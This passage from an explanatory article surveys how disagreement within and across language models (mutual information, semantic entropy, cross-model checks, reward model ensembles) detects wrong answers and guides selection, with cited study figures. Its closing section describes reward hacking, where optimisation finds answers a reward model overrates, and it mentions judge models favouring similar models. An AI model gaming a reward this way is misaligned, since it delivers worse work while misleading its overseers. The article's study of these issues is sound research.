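| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Researchers commonly call the three columns total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They reason that if we knew which member had the right probabilities, only that member's entropy would remain. The rest comes from not knowing which member to believe, so they call it epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists applications from medical diagnosis to autonomous driving.

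Mutual information can be computed without labels, but it does not equal the gain from averaging. For the two models that gave rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mutual information is 0.15 in the units of the log loss. The gain from the arithmetic mean was 0.08 if it rained and 0.36 if it did not.

If each member of a language model ensemble gives a single answer and we treat it as certain, the average entropy is zero, so the mutual information equals the vote entropy and all the disagreement counts as epistemic. That would be a mistake when the members are samples from one model, because their vote entropy estimates only the total uncertainty of the model's answers.

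### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. A very large ensemble whose probabilities of rain are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits, even though statisticians often use such a spread to represent complete ignorance. If half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, although the ensemble has ruled out every probability in between. The higher value makes sense as a measure of information, because a single observation would show which half was right, but it is harder to defend as a measure of ignorance.

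They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be added together. A model that has seen no data should arguably have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the outcome is random.

In their experiments on images, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew in three of four combinations of dataset and method. More examples don't make the images less noisy, so the estimate must have included some epistemic uncertainty. When they reduced the training images to a few pixels across, the accuracy of the deep ensembles fell sharply, but the mutual information stayed low and nearly constant. Low mutual information is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its task.

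Bickford Smith and colleagues object to a different part of the interpretation. People often take epistemic uncertainty to be how much uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. Mutual information only estimates that amount, using the model's current distribution over its parameters, and the estimate can be far off. They think it can still help in active learning, because it approximates how much information the next label would give about the parameters.

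Whether extra data would reduce epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case that we can picture as two machines. The first prints 0 or 1 at random. The second always prints the same digit, but nobody knows which, and all the training data come from the first machine. The uncertainty about the second machine is one bit, all of it epistemic by the mutual information formula. More data from the first machine would never reduce this uncertainty, though a single printout from the second would remove it.

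This formula applies to ideal beliefs about the two machines, which an ensemble of networks may not represent. If training leads every network to the best available prediction, they will all give the second machine a 50% chance of printing 1. Their disagreement is then zero, although one bit of epistemic uncertainty remains. Young also argues that when networks are trained to fit one dataset exactly, their disagreement away from the data depends on how large the designer made the random starting parameters. If so, the disagreement among five networks about an unfamiliar input does not measure how much there is to learn about it.

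### Semantic entropy

A further problem with free text is that two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Counting "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as three answers would make the vote entropy high, even though the model gave the same answer each time.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings instead of the wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The calculation has four steps:

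1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, for example ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise implication, makes this judgement.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to add up to one. If the probabilities are not available, use the share of samples in each cluster.
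4. Calculate the entropy of the clusters.

Suppose ten samples all have different wordings, but six give one date for an event, three give another and one gives a third. The entropy of the wordings is 3.32 bits. If the share of samples giving each date is used as its probability, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, the same as for the votes for A, B and C.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without clustering. The models included versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old. For biographies, the researchers split the text into separate claims, wrote questions about each claim, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

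They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and not a wrong consensus.

Later methods try to avoid dividing answers into strict clusters or taking many samples. In *Generating with Confidence* (2023), Lin, Trivedi and Sun score the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1. One of their measures is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If every pair is either identical in meaning or completely different, this equals 1 − Σp² for the clusters, so it extends the one-hot ambiguity to answers that are partly alike. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates a form of entropy from graded similarities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) predicts semantic entropy from a model's internal values while it produces a single answer, which avoids repeated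 sampling.

### Errors in clustering

Semantic entropy depends on the model that compares the answers, and that model's mistakes can raise or lower it. The clusters of six, three and one have an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the model fails to recognise a paraphrase and splits the six answers into two groups of three, the entropy rises to 1.90 bits. If it misses the difference between the two most common dates and merges their clusters, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Merging is probably the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a real conflict look like agreement.

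Even a careful reader may not know whether two answers belong in the same cluster. "In 1969" implies "in the 1960s", but not the other way round, so the rule of mutual implication puts them in different clusters, even though they agree for somebody who only wants to know the decade. Longer answers contain more details that could differ, and two paragraphs that agree on the main point may end up in separate clusters because one mentions an extra fact.

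The entropy can also depend on the order of the answers. To save time, the original procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. Suppose the comparing model accepts "around 1905" as equivalent to both "around 1900" and "around 1910", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If "around 1905" comes first, all three answers join one cluster and the entropy is zero. If "around 1900" comes first, "around 1910" forms its own cluster and the entropy, calculated from each cluster's share of the answers, is 0.92 bits.

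## How well does disagreement detect wrong language-model answers?

Even with perfect clustering, semantic entropy can miss a wrong answer that a model keeps repeating, because the samples reflect only that model's probabilities. If a model has a 95% probability of answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, ten sampled answers will all be "Sydney" about 60% of the time.

A different model might say Canberra. Cross-model disagreement, which is disagreement between different models, can therefore reveal errors that repeated sampling can't. Suppose model A gives the same answer every time, and we compare it with model B:

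| Model A | Model B | Do A's samples disagree? | Do A and B disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | no |
| wrong | gives a different answer | no | yes |
| wrong | gives the same wrong answer | no | no |
| right | wrong | no | yes |

Comparing A with B catches A's error unless B makes the same one, and it raises a false alarm whenever A is right and B is wrong. Whether the comparison is worthwhile depends on how often it catches errors and how often it raises false alarms.

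### Agreement between samples of one model

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether vote share is a good measure of confidence. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for a total of about 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

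Answers with a higher vote share were more often right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the relation was weak. The rank correlation, which would be 0 if there were no relation, was between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, many answers with a high vote share were wrong:

| Model | Wrong, all answers | Answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 | Wrong, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
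| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, keeping only the answers with a high vote share would lower the error rate from 52% to 48%, which is hardly worth drawing 50 samples. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the models, but it was no more accurate than mini without step-by-step reasoning on the same questions. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

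On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with a high vote share for every student who tried the question. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors don't all come from one unlucky wording. The students did not record which version of each model they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known model versions. GPT-4.1 and mini were both right on 48% of them, with average vote shares of 0.89 and 0.82.

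Ding also ran a small test on three newer models from Anthropic, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The error rate on such answers was 20% for Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, and 43% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Ding calls this test exploratory and warns against comparing the figures directly with those for GPT-4.1, partly because he couldn't control how randomly the Claude models sampled. The results still suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company or to older models.

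Disagreement can be even less reliable for detecting wrong answers from small models. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on each of the 198 GPQA questions. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Guessing would give 25%. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least, which Bahuguna leaves as an open problem.

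A majority vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. For example, if the model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over 64 samples is right only a few percent of the time. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a great deal on some of the other questions. The percentages include questions where the drop was very small, so they somewhat overstate the harm.

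Bahuguna tested two measures based on the probabilities the model computes while writing. One of them, the average entropy over a whole response, was a poor guide to wrong answers. It mostly reflected how predictable the wording was, because only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a typical response was the answer.

The probability of the answer letter was not a much better guide to whether the answer was right. Even in samples that disagreed with Qwen's most frequent answer, the letter it wrote was typically over 700 million times as probable as the next most likely option, presumably because the reasoning before the letter had already settled the choice. Very large margins were somewhat more common among right answers across all questions, but they didn't distinguish right from wrong samples on the same question.

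### Adding answers from other models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, extend self-consistency to several models. Like Lin, Trivedi and Sun, they score the similarity of answers from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). They then calculate three quantities:

- **Within-model disagreement** is 1 minus the average similarity of two answers from the model under test.
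- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between an answer from that model and an answer from a comparison model.
- **The cross-model term** is total uncertainty minus within-model disagreement.

If a model always answers Sydney, its within-model disagreement is 0. If only a fifth of the comparison models' answers are Sydney, the total uncertainty and the cross-model term are both 0.8. If all of them are Sydney, both are 0, and the method does not detect the error.

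Hamidieh and colleagues call within-model disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and the cross-model term epistemic uncertainty, and describe the total as their sum. But within-model disagreement cancels in that sum, so the total measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of the comparison models. The cross-model term can be negative. Suppose 60% of a model's sampled answers are Canberra and 40% are Sydney, while the comparison models' answers are all Canberra. The within-model disagreement is 0.48, but the total is 0.40 because the comparison models always give the model's more frequent answer. The cross-model term is therefore −0.08.

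They tested the method on five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The ten tasks included question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarising. To keep compute equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five.

Total uncertainty had a higher AUROC, averaged over the five models, than within-model disagreement on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on questions asked in a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. In a separate test on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

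To see whether the method catches repeated errors, Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model disagreement. The cross-model term was significantly higher for the wrong answers than for the right ones. It was less useful where the model's own samples already disagreed, and it isn't a replacement for within-model disagreement. Here is the accuracy of the remaining answers after discarding the 20% that each measure rates as most uncertain:

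| Task | Within-model disagreement | Cross-model term alone | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gains are modest, and accuracy fell on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weaker results there to questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions may also contribute, since a comparison model that repeats the same myth won't disagree.

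Cross-model disagreement detects wrong answers best when a question has one right answer that the models express similarly, and when their wrong answers vary. It works worst when the models are good at different questions, because one model may be right while the others are wrong, and their disagreement then counts against a correct answer. Disagreement also counts against good summaries, because a text can be summarized well in many ways.

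### Pooling answers from a team

One can also pool all the models' answers instead of testing one model against the others. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, divided about 40 samples per question equally among the models in a team and calculated the semantic entropy of the whole pool. They used 11 sets of questions and 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters.

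The gain from using a team depends on which single model it is compared with. Among 586 teams of strong and similarly able models, the AUROC of the pooled entropy was on average 5.6% higher than that of the team's median member used alone with the same number of samples. It was only 1.8% higher than the best member's, which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. Still, 92% of these teams beat their best member, and people often don't know in advance which member that is.

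Teams chose less well when some members were weak. When Till and colleagues selected teams only for similar ability among their members, 68% of the teams beat their best member. Weaker models more often give a wrong answer when the others are right, which raises the team's entropy even when its answer is correct. Suppose a strong model gives the right answer in all 20 samples, while a weak one gives it in 10 and spreads the other 10 over wrong answers. The team's most frequent answer is right, but the team's entropy is well above the strong model's, which is zero.

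Voting can also reject a correct answer. If one of four models has learned an obscure fact and the other three make the same error, the wrong answer gets about three quarters of the votes. Till and colleagues suggest giving more weight to models known to be strong in a subject, but they did not test this.

### A second model's surprise

Sampling from several models is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take one answer from the first model and have a second model read it without writing anything. At each piece of the answer, the second model computes probabilities for what comes next, so one can see how likely it considered the piece that the first model wrote. If an answer has T pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the second model's surprise is

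exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T),

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. For an answer of two pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the surprise is 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, the surprise would be 2. Researchers call this quantity perplexity.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the second model's surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. The second model's surprise did better in 12 of 15 pairs of models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its advantage was much smaller, at 0.62 against 0.58. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the first model's entropy was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

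The method fails when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first. In one test, Qwen-7B read answers from Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a supporting passage, a task on which the two models were almost equally accurate. Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. Unusual phrasing can also cause false alarms, because the second model may assign a low probability to an answer's wording even if it would have given the same answer in other words.

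Gorbett and Jana also compared several ways of using a second model as a verifier, meaning a model that checks another's answers. The table gives the mean AUROC over pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate, with semantic entropy from ten samples of the first model for comparison:

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
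| Surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Entropy while reading the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether its own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model whether the answer was right worked little better than chance on three of the four tasks. Having the second model answer the question itself worked best on three tasks, though this takes more computation. On TriviaQA without a passage, semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among one model's own answers, did as well as any cross-model signal.

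The AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K is less impressive because the second model was often far more accurate than the first. In one pair, Llama-1B solved 37% of the problems and Qwen-7B solved 90%. If their errors were unrelated and they never gave the same wrong number, Qwen would disagree with every wrong answer from Llama and with 10% of the right ones, which would give an AUROC of 0.95. But anyone who has run Qwen could use its answers instead of using them to check Llama's.

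All seven models in these experiments were small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The second model was never less accurate than the first, so the results don't show whether a weaker model could check a stronger one. But the second model didn't always need to be much stronger. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of equal size from different companies. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model did help, probably because it had learned facts that the first had not.

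### When different models give the same wrong answer

Every cross-model method depends on models making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same ones. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong. Including all questions would have been misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

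| | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, then, comparing two models' answers would catch every question that only one of them gets wrong, but would typically miss 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

Random choice is a low standard, however. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include plausible wrong options, so people answering independently would also often choose the same one. The figures therefore don't prove that the models learned their errors from the same data, but disagreement can't reveal a shared error, whatever its cause.

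Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different companies reduces agreement on wrong answers, but by different amounts on Helm and Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. On Hugging Face, sharing a company was associated with an increase of about 7 points, and sharing a basic architecture with a further 8.

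Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The estimated agreement on wrong answers rose from 60% to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points. Faulty questions may explain part of this pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes few others.

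Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models give to each option. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

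As Till and colleagues point out, this can be true even though their teams gained more when the models were stronger. Stronger models may share more errors, which makes a team less useful, but each may also repeat its own errors more consistently, which makes disagreement among a single model's answers even less useful. The largest models Till and colleagues used had 141 billion parameters, so it's hard to say which effect is larger in the most capable models of 2026.

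Ding's test on Claude gives some evidence about newer models. He compared the most frequent answers of each Claude model with those of GPT-4.1 on 46 GPQA questions. To estimate how often their wrong answers would match by coincidence, he shuffled the answers between questions, keeping the number of times each model gave each letter:

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by coincidence |
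|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The difference is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, and the numbers of questions are very small. Both companies' models usually gave the shared wrong answers high vote shares, so combining within-model and cross-model disagreement wouldn't have caught them either. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. On one of these, all four chose D when the official answer was B. Ding warns that some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

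### How much does a fixed preference explain?

Samples from one model might agree on a wrong answer simply because the model usually gives that answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, about 80% of its samples will agree on it, even if the samples are independent. Or the samples might agree more often than the model's usual answer rates would predict, in which case something else must be causing the extra agreement.

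Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, try to separate these possibilities. They use Ding's data, in which several students often sampled the same question with the same model. Each student's set of 50 samples is a run. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a run whose most frequent answer is wrong, and record its vote share.
2. From the other runs on that question, estimate how often the model gives the right answer and how it divides the rest among the wrong ones.
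3. Simulate many runs of independent samples with these probabilities, and keep those in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the average vote share in the simulated runs by the average in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference explains all the agreement, and a ratio of 0.7 means that it explains 70%. Estimating the preference from other runs matters because a run's own votes would predict its agreement too well.

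Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 families. They took four runs of 32 samples per question, all with the same prompt:

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 models | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Open-weight models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

A fixed preference explains most of the wrong agreement on GPQA, where many samples can give the same tempting option. It leaves 22% to 41% unexplained for GPT-4.1 on AIME, but explains all of it for the open-weight models. Their ratios slightly exceed 1 because random errors in the estimated preferences increase the agreement in the simulations. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by running the method on simulated data with known preferences.

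Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4.1 and open-weight data differ in collection method as well as model. Every GPT-4.1 run came from students using their own prompts, while every open-weight run used one fixed prompt. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1's samples influence each other in a way that other models' samples don't.

Different prompts could produce the gap by themselves. For example, four runs on one AIME question might favour two wrong answers, with 80% of the samples saying 42 in two runs and 80% saying 17 in the other two. If we hold back one of the runs that favoured 42, the other three together give 17 about 53% of the time and 42 about 27%. The simulated runs will then have a vote share of about 0.53, compared with 0.8 in the real run, a ratio of about 0.67. This gap appears even though the samples within each run are independent, because the preferred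 answer changes from one prompt to another.

Two results fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, the simulated agreement on AIME was higher than the real agreement. GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step reasoning has the lowest ratio on both question sets, and it had almost seven runs per question while the others had about two and a half, so its estimate mixes more prompts together. This doesn't prove that the prompts are responsible, but it reduces the need to assume that GPT-4.1 has a special property.

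A fixed preference also isn't necessarily harmless or accidental. Faulty training data could have created it, and the method doesn't examine where preferences come from. But the results suggest that more samples with the same prompt are unlikely to expose a wrong consensus. Larger models may not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which errors repeated across samples did not become rarer as models grew, and all four types of detection method had difficulty with them.

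The vote share still has some value. In the GPT-4.1 data, Zhang and colleagues found that its AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Among the answers with high agreement, between 42% and 83% were right. Ten matching answers are therefore some evidence that the answer is correct, but we can't tell how much without testing the model on similar questions with known answers.

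### Changing the question or consulting a source

An easy way to test for disagreement on a multiple-choice question is to change the order of the options. Ding did this on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. When the order changed, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose the last option, D, only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

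Some of the agreement in the original runs therefore came from an answer's position rather than its content. If a model answers C fifty times out of fifty but changes its answer when that option moves to A, the agreement is poor evidence that the answer is correct. Shuffling the options can expose this problem, but it won't help when the model has learned something false, because the model will choose that answer in any position.

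A check against outside evidence, such as a database or a reliable document, could catch such an error even if every model shared it. Adding a document to the prompt does not provide the same check. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments on TriviaQA, a passage raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen model tested from 21% to 41%, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 67% without a passage and 43% with one. Four of the five signals they compared also detected errors slightly less well when the models had a passage. Models that read the same text can all misread it in the same way, so their agreement is no more independent than before.

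An outside check has to compare the finished answer with the source, for example by looking up the capital of Australia and seeing whether it matches the answer. Till and colleagues think retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents for a model, would probably complement their method, but they leave combining the two to later work.

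## Can disagreement help choose among candidate outputs?

A disagreement score is the same for every candidate in a set, so it can't show which one to use. If a language model writes four summaries of an article and their average dissimilarity is 0.6, that figure indicates only how much the model's outputs vary on this task.

Choosing one candidate also gives up the guarantee in Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition that the squared error of the members' mean never exceeds the members' average squared error. Summaries have no mean, so the earlier predictions of 3, 5 and 10 serve as an example. Picking one of them at random instead of using their mean adds the ambiguity, 8.67, to the expected squared error. A more careful choice can do better. Choosing 5, the prediction closest to the mean, gives a smaller error than the mean if the true value is 4. But if the true value is 10, its squared error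 is 25, slightly more than the members' average of 24.67.

Disagreement can still help with selection if we instead measure it between one candidate and the rest, among several scorers of the same candidate, or among the models that could supply candidates.

### The most typical candidate

Take the four summaries, and score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C | D | Average similarity to the others |
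|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.13 |

The last column averages 0.4, which gives the dissimilarity of 0.6. The same comparisons therefore provide a disagreement score for the set and a score for each summary. Summary A is the most typical, so a rule that selects the centre of the set would choose it.

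Self-consistency is a simple case of this rule. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the most typical answer is the one with the most votes.

The general version is minimum Bayes risk selection, which treats every candidate as a possible right answer. For each candidate, it calculates the average loss from giving that candidate when one of the others is right, and it chooses the candidate with the lowest average. With squared error, the average loss of candidate i is

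(Vᵢ − V̄)² + a.

The ambiguity a is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the one closest to the mean. In the example, that was the 5, with an average loss of 1 + 8.67 = 9.67. The calculation assumes that the truth is distributed like the candidates, and it is only as reliable as that assumption. Weather forecasters need a similar assumption for the spread of their forecasts to match their error.

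Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, apply the idea to open-ended text without using another model to compare or score the candidates. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare every pair of texts by the single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases they share. For each of the three, divide the number of shared items by the number of different items in the two texts together, and add up the results.
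2. Split the texts into two groups with as little similarity as possible between them, and keep the larger group.
3. Repeat this until no clean split is left. A split is clean if the similarity across it is below 80% of the total for the less connected group.
4. From the remaining group, return the text with the highest total similarity to the others.

The splitting matters when the candidates form conflicting groups. If six summaries follow one reading of an article and four follow another, then without the splitting, a vague summary that borrows from both might have the highest total similarity.

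Choi and Li tested the method on programming and mathematics problems, with 16 candidates per problem from small Qwen and Llama models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| How the output was chosen | Qwen, code | Qwen, mathematics | Llama, code | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output, on average | 69.9 | 71.0 | 18.3 | 38.8 |
| By a language model acting as judge | 65.2 | 74.7 | 7.3 | 38.7 |
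| Lowest perplexity | 73.2 | 78.0 | 33.5 | 48.0 |
| ModeX | 75.6 | 78.0 | 32.3 | 49.3 |
| By a reward model | – | 82.0 | – | 63.0 |

ModeX did better than a single output in all four columns. Its advantage over selecting by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, is much less clear. For Qwen, the published figures for the two methods are identical on five of seven measures, including all four for summarising, so one row may contain a copying mistake. The main comparison also omits a plain vote on the final answers, the obvious alternative in mathematics.

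Using a reward model, trained to score answers, to choose among Llama's candidates solved 63% of the mathematics problems. The candidates must therefore often have included a right answer that ModeX didn't select because it wasn't typical.

Choi and Li warn that shared wording is an imperfect sign of shared meaning, so the method may pass over a good answer in unusual words. With programs, it seems likely to make the opposite mistake and treat two as agreeing when they behave differently, since they may differ by only one character. Choi and Li also note that the method can reinforce a wrong consensus. They attribute this to the underlying model, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

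Choosing the most typical answer works less well when the candidates come from models of unequal ability. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) took one answer per question from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using trivia questions, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of general instructions. Three methods that select by similarity averaged between 59.8% and 60.5%, which was better than picking an answer at random (54.2%) but worse than always using the best of the four models (62.7%). If three weaker models give similar answers, a better answer from the fourth looks like an outlier.

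### Penalising disagreement among scorers

An alternative is to have several models score each candidate, and to distrust a candidate if its scores vary. The usual rule gives each candidate a combined score of

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, it works as follows for two candidates:

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Variance | Combined score |
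|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 6, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 5.7, 5.5, 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.027 | 5.49 |

X has the higher mean, but Y wins once the penalty applies.

The decomposition gives part of the reason to distrust X. Chen and colleagues apply it to models that judge answers. The variance of the scores is their ambiguity, and the scorers' average squared error can't be smaller than that, as shown earlier. The three scorers of X are therefore typically off by about 2.4 points or more, whatever X's true score is. For Y the lower bound is only 0.027.

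The bound doesn't show whether the mean score is too high or too low. If X's true score is 6 and Y's is 5.5, the penalty makes us select the worse candidate. The reason to use a penalty is that choosing the highest of many scores favors overrated candidates. Suppose a thousand candidates are all worth exactly 5. For half of them the mean score is usually within 0.1 of the truth, and for the other half it is often off by 1 or more. The candidate with the highest mean will almost certainly come from the second half, and its score will be much too high. Subtracting something for variance counteracts this bias.

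The right penalty depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide all the scores in the table by ten, the means become 0.6 and 0.55, but the variances shrink a hundredfold. With λ still at 0.5, X now wins by 0.57 to 0.55. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead subtract the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the mean.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that disagreement between reward models trained on comparisons can depend on arbitrary constants in their scores. A reward model is usually trained on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. These labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores fits the labels equally well. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 2. Both answers have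 a mean score of 2, and the models seem to disagree only about the first. Adding 2 to the first model's scores makes them 3 and 4, which moves the disagreement to the second answer even though neither model's preferences have changed. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training that keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers use reward models to choose among a language model's answers and to train the language model to write answers that score well. Either way, a large enough search finds answers that score higher than their quality warrants. The reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

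In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of five reward models reduces overoptimization. The five shared the same pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the examples. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, supplying the preference labels for training and measuring the true quality of the chosen answers. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

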